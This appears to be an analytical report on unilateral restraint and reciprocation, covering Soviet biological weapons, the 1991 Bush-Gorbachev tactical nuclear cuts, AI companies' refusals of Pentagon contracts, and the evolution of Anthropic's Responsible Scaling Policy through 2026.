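| Soviet intelligence chiefs knew that the American programme had ended | Inferred by Zilinskas, because they would have seen the raw intelligence |
| General Yefim Smirnov told other generals that the Americans had hidden their programme | Inferred by Zilinskas from Smirnov's interests and the habits of military intelligence |
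| The deception caused the Soviet expansion | Unproven; Leitenberg rejects it |

Zilinskas's inference about the intelligence chiefs is shakier than it looks, because the raw intelligence they received included the American lies.

The motives of the people who promoted the expansion are somewhat clearer. Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, wanted money for modern genetics. The Soviet Union had neglected the field for decades because Stalin and Khrushchev backed the crank theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Former colleagues said Ovchinnikov cared little about biological weapons. He reportedly explained that the party would never pay for medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the remark may be apocryphal. Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had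 made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests Nixon's decision may have strengthened those officers' case. If so, better proof of the American renunciation might have helped the officers.

It might also have made no difference, because the men who favoured expansion had a case for it whatever they believed about the United States. Soviet generals wanted to match any biological weapons the Americans were still developing, as they did with most American military technology. If the Americans had stopped, a secret programme would give the Soviet Union weapons that no rival possessed or was preparing to defend against. Zilinskas counts this prospect of surprise among the main reasons for the expansion. He also thinks that planners had in mind using the weapons against China, which had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969 and was not restrained by Nixon's announcement.

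### Bush and Gorbachev, autumn 1991

In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners attempted a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev that collapsed within three days. Throughout the coup, American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. They worried most about tactical weapons, the short-range shells, bombs, mines and missiles meant for use on or near a battlefield, because these were small, widely scattered and easy to move. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were also about to become independent with Soviet warheads on their territory.

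On 5 September Bush asked his advisers for a dramatic set of nuclear cuts, and on 27 September he announced them on television. For *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2012) interviewed officials who had worked on the cuts. The military had considered only what the United States would do. Civilians at the Pentagon added an explicit challenge to the Soviet Union to do the same, and the speech listed the steps that would count as a match. Most of the American cuts would go ahead whatever the Soviet Union did.

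Gorbachev made his own announcement on 5 October. An American delegation had just reached Moscow to urge him to respond, and Soviet officials gave the delegates the text of his speech. Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, added details in January 1992.

| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all, about 2,100 | Destroy all | Reaffirmed |
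| Land mines | None left to destroy | Destroy all | Reaffirmed |
| Air-defence warheads | None left to destroy | Share to be destroyed not stated | Destroy half |
| Naval weapons | Remove all from ships and destroy about half | Remove all from ships and destroy some | Destroy a third |
| Air-launched weapons | Keep; NATO reportedly cut its bombs in Europe from 1,400 to 700 that October | Withdraw from front-line units only if the United States did | Destroy half |

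Bush also took American long-range bombers off alert. Crews stood down the next day, for the first time in more than 30 years. Gorbachev promised the same for Soviet bombers, which were not routinely on alert anyway, and said he would take 503 long-range missiles off alert.

That November, the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's proposals covered 75% of the Soviet Union's tactical nuclear weapons, according to a summary by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The CIA doubted that he could carry them out. The National Security Archive published a Soviet planning paper from the *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary*, the papers of one of Gorbachev's advisers. The plan allowed eight or nine months to remove the naval weapons from the fleet and set deadlines for destroying warheads, from 1995 for naval weapons to 2000 for artillery shells and tactical missiles.

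### What Russia carried out

Neither government could inspect the other's withdrawals. Satellites could detect bombers parked without crews, but a warhead is small enough to hide in a truck, and outsiders did not know how many warheads the Soviet Union had to begin with. Koch explains that the Soviet promise to put naval weapons in "central storage" apparently meant only that a particular directorate of the defence ministry would be in charge of them, wherever they were. Many American observers thought it meant the weapons would be moved to a few sites far from the fleet.

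The military quickly finished the most urgent part, moving the last tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics to Russia by early May 1992. The United States finished its own withdrawals that summer. Its total nuclear stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later.

The two governments agreed to report their progress to each other. Russia's reports contained less and less information, and eventually the exchange stopped. The United States still considered the pledges politically binding, while several Russian officials denied that Russia had any obligations under them. Many of them reportedly saw the initiatives as a reminder of a time when their country was weak.

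The State Department found Russia in compliance with the initiatives in the early 2020s, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The conservative Heritage Foundation, in its *Annual Compliance Report*, accused Russia of violating them and the State Department of overlooking the violations. The department's 2023 edition of *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* had a heading for the initiatives, but the 2025 edition had none in the same place.

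Russia clearly made large reductions. The American government has estimated Russia's remaining tactical arsenal at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, far below the Soviet total, though many of the old warheads would have worn out by now anyway. Without inspections, nobody outside Russia can say whether it destroyed everything it had promised to. When the US Senate approved a treaty on long-range weapons in 2010, it required the president to seek talks aimed at verifiable cuts in tactical weapons. Koch took this as a sign that senators did not want to repeat Bush's method.

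The American officials she interviewed nevertheless considered the initiatives a success. They had been willing to make the cuts alone, so even an incomplete Soviet response was a gain.

### Why the Soviet Union matched Bush's cuts but not Nixon's

By 1991 the two governments trusted each other much more than in 1969, when Americans were fighting a Soviet-backed army in Vietnam. They had signed two treaties under which each inspected the other's missiles. But the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. Leitenberg reports that Western leaders and officials raised it with Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly told Bush it did not exist. About two months after the last of these exchanges, he matched Bush's cuts in nuclear weapons. Trust between the two leaders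 therefore cannot explain why Gorbachev gave up thousands of warheads but kept the biological weapons programme.

The coup might explain it, since it discredited the hard-liners Gorbachev had relied on. Yeltsin's experience suggests that discrediting them was not enough either. In 1992 he admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the same military officials in charge. Talks on Western access to the military's biological laboratories failed in 1996, and those laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders.

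Fear of losing control of warheads explains more, including the speed of both announcements and their emphasis on small weapons that a breakaway government or a thief could seize. The National Intelligence Council's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991) judged that keeping central authority over nuclear weapons was also one of Gorbachev's major aims for long-range forces. Soviet leaders had no such fear about biological weapons in 1971, when the state was intact and they could keep the programme secret.

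Bush's offer probably helped Gorbachev with this problem. Koch argues that Ukraine and the other republics would have resisted handing over warheads that would enlarge Russia's arsenal, but were much more willing to give them up to be destroyed under an arrangement with the United States. If she is right, American restraint worked partly by changing what the republics would accept.

Each side's own interest in giving up the weapons fits the evidence best, because it also explains why each quickly matched the other's cuts only where the weapons had become a burden, and refused other proposals. American naval officers found nuclear weapons a nuisance because they complicated port visits. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, thought the army's nuclear shells were expensive and irrelevant, and after German reunification many short-range weapons in Europe could have hit only German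 soil. According to a CIA assessment of November 1991, Soviet troop withdrawals had already sharply reduced the tactical nuclear systems facing NATO. Gorbachev also needed to save money. But when he proposed that both sides withdraw air-launched weapons from front-line units, the Americans declined, because those weapons mattered to NATO. When Bush proposed eliminating all land-based missiles with several warheads, on which Soviet forces relied heavily, Gorbachev did not respond.

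It is hard to say how much of what Gorbachev pledged was a response to Bush. He was already reducing some of the same forces, and some of his other pledges announced existing plans. But his list followed Bush's closely and went further than American officials had expected. Bush's speech probably affected the timing and breadth of the Soviet cuts more than their direction.

The visibility of the withdrawals explains little. Reporters watched the United States destroy its germ stocks, but neither country watched the other dismantle its artillery shells. Gorbachev also had less need to be sure of the Americans, because he would have wanted his own warheads out of the republics even if the United States had secretly kept a few hundred shells. His response is therefore poor evidence that an unverified promise can persuade a doubtful rival.

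Both presidents could do without inspections largely because they kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could still deter an attack. A frontier developer that stops training its most capable models has no equivalent reserve unless it keeps the chips and staff to resume.

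## AI companies that refused military work

When a company turns down a military contract, its rivals find out quickly because the customer starts looking for another supplier. Google turned down such work in 2018, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. A refusal can lead rivals to expand by taking the business, in which case the companies' decisions are strategic substitutes. It can also lead a rival's staff or customers to expect the same limit, and the rival may feel pressed to adopt it.

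Neither company presented its refusal as a way to make others refuse, and neither refusal limited how fast the company trained new models. Anthropic addressed training speed in a separate safety policy. The two cases are therefore evidence about how competitors respond to restraint, but neither was a deliberate attempt at Schelling's tactic.

### Google leaves Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Fortune (2018) reported that on 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven" when the contract expired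 in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

Six days later Google published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google would decide what these phrases covered, and it is unclear whether they covered Maven, since the company maintained that its work there was only image recognition. According to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The list of forbidden applications ended with a warning that it "may evolve".

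The Maven contract was worth only $9 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. That October Google declined to bid for a much larger one, JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes two reasons. Google could not be sure that the work would fit its principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked. It might therefore have lost even if it had bid. Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported that the Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019, then scrapped the contract in 2021 and planned to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon.

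Microsoft and Amazon also took on Maven work. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, found contracts worth about $30 million for Microsoft, starting in 2019, and $20 million for Amazon, starting in 2020. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had a $91.2 million Maven contract from September 2020 to November 2022. But Poulson doubts that any company simply took over from Google (*Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, 2023). Maven also used satellite images and social media, and the public records don't show which company worked on which part.

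Amazon and Microsoft publicly rejected Google's example. Jeff Bezos, then the head of Amazon, said in 2018 that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said he wanted the military to have the nation's best technology. Both companies were established government suppliers and would probably have competed for this work whatever Google did. Google's withdrawal had more effect on who did the work than on whether it was done. Neither company showed any sign of feeling pressed to adopt a similar limit.

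### The pledge disappears

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. When an AFP reporter asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). The post, Google's *Responsible AI*, gave general reasons for rewriting the principles. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which Google thought democracies should win by working with like-minded companies, partly to support national security. Google said it would replace the list of forbidden uses with a judgement about whether the benefits of particular work substantially outweighed the risks.

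By then other developers had also moved towards military work. OpenAI had dropped a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic arranged to supply its AI model, Claude, through Palantir. It is unclear how much these moves influenced Google, whose post named no competitor. The post did cite competition as a reason to loosen the restriction, which had not restrained Google's competitors in nearly seven years.

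The pledge was also easy to drop. Google had signed no contract to keep it and faced no penalty for changing it. Its staff had been the main check on its military work, and their influence had shrunk. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened workers' leverage and that Google had closed many of the internal forums where they used to organise.

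### Anthropic's two exceptions

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on classified American networks. Its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

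In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the wording. This chronology comes from a federal appeals court's opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that emails released in one of Anthropic's lawsuits show the same disagreement between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei held to the two limits throughout.

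Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused publicly on 26 February. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He said a promise to obey the law was not enough, because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons partly because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic was otherwise willing to help with intelligence analysis, cyber operations and operational planning, so it refused much less than Google had in 2018.

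According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He also promised that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the company would help it switch smoothly to another provider. This offer was considerate to soldiers who relied on Claude, but it also made the refusal easier for the Pentagon to ignore.

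The next day President Trump announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and OpenAI reached an agreement to put its models on classified networks. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that news of all three came within a few hours. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

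Michael told reporters that by 10 September about 90% of the military's classified work had moved to other models, including everything on Maven, which was now using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". He had an interest in saying the change had gone well, but nobody disputes that rivals took over the work.

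The courts have split over the designation, which the Pentagon made under two laws. In late August a federal judge in California found the designation under one law to be "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

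### What the other companies signed

OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected, but said it had kept Anthropic's two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes some of the contract's wording. Nolan's report is the source for Google's terms.

| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
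|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limits | No mass domestic surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI, 27 February | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | AI may not independently direct weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| OpenAI, 2 March | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Unchanged |
| Google, late April | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" weapons without appropriate human oversight |

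The first version of OpenAI's deal relied almost entirely on existing law. Amodei had objected to the Pentagon's wording for the same reason. Employees objected to the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March OpenAI added a clause that forbids surveillance using commercially acquired personal data, the practice Amodei had described four days earlier.

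This is the best evidence in either case that one company's refusal can pressure a rival to adopt similar limits. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so its staff and customers could judge it by them. But OpenAI's agreement matched those limits only in part. The weapons clause still allows whatever law and policy allow. OpenAI argues that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, while its agreement covers only models in the cloud. That excludes a model inside a drone, but not obviously one in a data centre that picks the drone's targets. The surveillance clause may also have been a small concession for the Pentagon, since OpenAI reports that officials already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

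The pressure then faded. When news broke in late April that Google was about to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", nearly 600 employees signed a protest letter, and about a thousand eventually did, but Google went ahead. Experts told Nolan that Google's statements about surveillance and weapons were not enforceable against the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said that Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent the government from doing something lawful. xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted "any lawful purpose", leaving Anthropic as the only holdout.

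Anthropic's rivals had little reason to doubt its sincerity, since it had visibly given up a contract worth up to $200 million and taken the government to court. But its refusal gave them a commercial reason to sign, and the government's response gave them another. Google could cite Anthropic's experience to argue that refusing the Pentagon's wording carried serious legal and business risks. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in asking for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Such punishment may deter rivals from following a company that refuses.

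The evidence from 2026 suggests that rivals took the business Anthropic gave up, though one of them partly matched its surveillance terms. OpenAI, Google and xAI would probably have won some classified work anyway, since they already had Pentagon contracts and Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Anthropic's exit gave them its share too, and it probably hastened OpenAI's deal, which came on the day of Hegseth's deadline. That deal weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. If all four developers had held out for the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting those limits and doing without the best models.

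OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, to settle with Anthropic, and not to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But it made these requests while accepting the contract, when it had little left to bargain with.

### Visible contracts and hidden use

A rival can't see what the military does with a model on a classified network, and it can read only the published parts of the contracts. OpenAI chose which passages of its agreement to release, and Bullock warned that other parts might undermine them. Biddle's employer, The Intercept, had to sue to get more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. In September it was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents of OpenAI's contract for classified work.

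The companies differ in how well they can check what is done with their models. OpenAI says it runs its own safety filters on the models it supplies and involves staff with security clearances, so it can verify that nobody crosses its limits. Google has no veto over lawful uses, and one of its researchers told Nolan that colleagues feared dangerous uses they could neither see nor verify. Outsiders cannot confirm OpenAI's claim, and as far as they can tell, Google's weaker wording may have made no difference in practice. A developer can therefore copy a competitor's contract terms without knowing whether those terms have prevented anything.

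Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the court majority in Washington as finding that Pentagon officials reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work they considered authorised. Safeguards built into a model are harder for a customer to ignore than a clause in a contract, but the customer cannot easily tell what else the developer has built in.

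## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. This is the best-known attempt by an AI developer to bind itself. The pledge concerned whether to build the next model, while Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over how a customer may use existing ones. Anthropic withdrew the pledge on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's wording.

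### Earlier gestures of restraint

OpenAI had made a related promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise gave rivals some reason to be careful, unlike an unconditional promise to swerve in a game of chicken, because only a safety-conscious project would qualify. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and by early 2026 it had not said that any did.

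Anthropic's first act of restraint was to delay releasing Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interpreted the delay as a costly signal. They argued that Anthropic had given up revenue to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have prompted. Toner also sat on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman complained to her that the report was too critical of the company.

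In Fearon's terms, the delay was a sunk cost, so it put no limit on the next model. It was also hard for rivals to see while it lasted, because Anthropic explained it publicly only when it was nearly over. OpenAI may not have known about the delay, so it could hardly have held back ChatGPT in response.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it scored 50% on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Higher levels required stronger security and tighter controls on use. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release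 "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It used "scaling" to mean any broad increase in capability, whether from more compute or better algorithms, so the pledge covered more than a compute cap would.

Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 600 units, a test should give a warning at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, but its next test would come by 396, still well short of 600.

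If a model triggered a test before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or once it had decided the test was too cautious and written a better one.

Anthropic would make these judgements itself. ARC Evals, an outside evaluator now called METR, advised it on the tests, but Anthropic ran them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

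The board could also amend the policy. It had to consult the Trust, which had no veto, and publish each change before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It also refused to judge its own models' risks by comparison with its competitors', writing in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

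Outsiders could read the policy and any test results Anthropic published after releasing a model, but they could not watch the training runs or the tests. They would not have caught the lapses that Anthropic (2026) lists from the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. These lapses were small, and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily. A rival would have had to rely on Anthropic to disclose a large lapse too.

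### What rivals copied

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for responsible capability scaling policies and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. It hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and begin a "race to the top", competing to solve safety problems.

Other developers published similar documents. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic promised to publish such frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

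Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. This is plausible, because the documents all use tests, thresholds and matching safeguards. But the British government had asked leading developers for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already working on one by then. Some of these frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic.

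A company can copy the structure of a framework without accepting much of a duty to stop.

| Document | Duty to stop | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training until the next level's safeguards are ready | The board can amend the policy |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Stop developing a model whose risk remains "critical" despite safeguards | OpenAI rates the risk |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Put development or release on hold, or take other precautions | Google chooses which |
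| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | In the extreme, do not build a model whose risks exceed set thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | As in 2023 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Withhold release until a review approves the safeguards | Google's adoption may depend on what other developers do |
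| OpenAI, April 2025 | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI attached conditions to its 2025 clause. Before relaxing its safeguards, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

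By April 2025 all three companies had reserved the right to take fewer precautions if others did. METR had suggested such clauses in 2023 because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. In Schelling's reciprocal arms control, two parties can restrain each other by threatening to resume. That threat may work less well among a dozen developers, because one careless company can release all the others from their promises and may not mind if they take fewer precautions.

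California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to proceed with a model only if they themselves determine that its risks are acceptable.

### Version 3.0

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were approaching the policy's next thresholds, one of which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME report.

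Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed those words from the next edition, version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company kept its existing safeguards and listed the measures it would take whatever its rivals did. Tougher measures, such as security strong enough to stop thieves working for a government, became recommendations to the whole industry.

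Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and might weaken them if its rivals' were weaker. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The 2024 clause also applied only when another developer was reaching a dangerous threshold, whereas the new policy leaves Anthropic free to reach one first.

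Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals, and the company grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports, for example, that the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that the expected harm from its models' known tendencies to misbehave was low. Rivals can use these reports to learn more than they could before about models they cannot buy. But Anthropic writes the reports, and an alarming one would not oblige it to stop.

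Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME the main reason for the change in an interview that Futurism quotes. "We felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training," he said. He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic makes the same argument in the new policy, writing that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a prediction about how rivals would respond to a pause. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, and it did not discuss how any particular rival would respond.

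Another reason Anthropic gave was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't prove that the risk was high. It had hoped to use the thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest security standards without government help.

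Williams and Freund describe another flaw in the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could force Anthropic to take very expensive precautions or pause, which gave it a reason not to declare it. Any developer that decides for itself whether its trigger has been met has the same incentive.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a pledge Anthropic would not keep. They still saw a drawback, because an actual pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and it might have moved others to act. They also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

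### Stopping if everyone else does

Anthropic's new policy still includes some conditional promises. They are in an appendix on "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
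| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue this | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise to delay while in the lead resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, except that it lapses when the rival gets close.

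Rivals would find it hard to trigger Anthropic's promise to match them. If four competitors each independently had an 80% chance of adopting strong safeguards, the chance that all four would do so is 41%, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence about each one. A competitor that became more careful on its own could expect at most a significant effort from Anthropic in return. The appendix does not require any delay in a close race with one careless competitor, the case that most worried Anthropic.

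Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had discussed this problem at the World Economic Forum in Davos five weeks before the rewrite. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. Amodei said he would also prefer a slower pace, but he saw no enforceable way to get China to slow down. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the question would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the two men suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

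If both were sincere, their companies may be in a coordination game like the one in the RAND model. But a company that intended to race no matter what could have given the same answers without giving anything up, because nobody expected every country to join.

### Changes since February 2026

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists four revisions between April and July. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover and "would strongly consider" doing so. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it changed who must receive a completely unredacted report, from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports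 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic also twice revised its threshold for automated AI research. The February version set it at the point where a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that progress in AI capabilities had to double, which is a stricter requirement than doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases where AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

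*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Under the 2025 policy, a comparable finding would have required Anthropic to pause unless it could protect its models from theft by governments. Under the new policy, Anthropic must report more and may face an outside review, but it has no general duty to pause. It gave up the pledge less than nine months before the pledge might have applied, though it might have judged the threshold differently if a pause had depended on that judgment.

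### Had Anthropic tied itself to the mast?

Critics of the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company had claimed to be bound like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The blogger thezvi collected their evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure their systems against state-backed hackers. When an online commenter complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, one of its senior researchers, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic had used the pledge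 to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to regulate.

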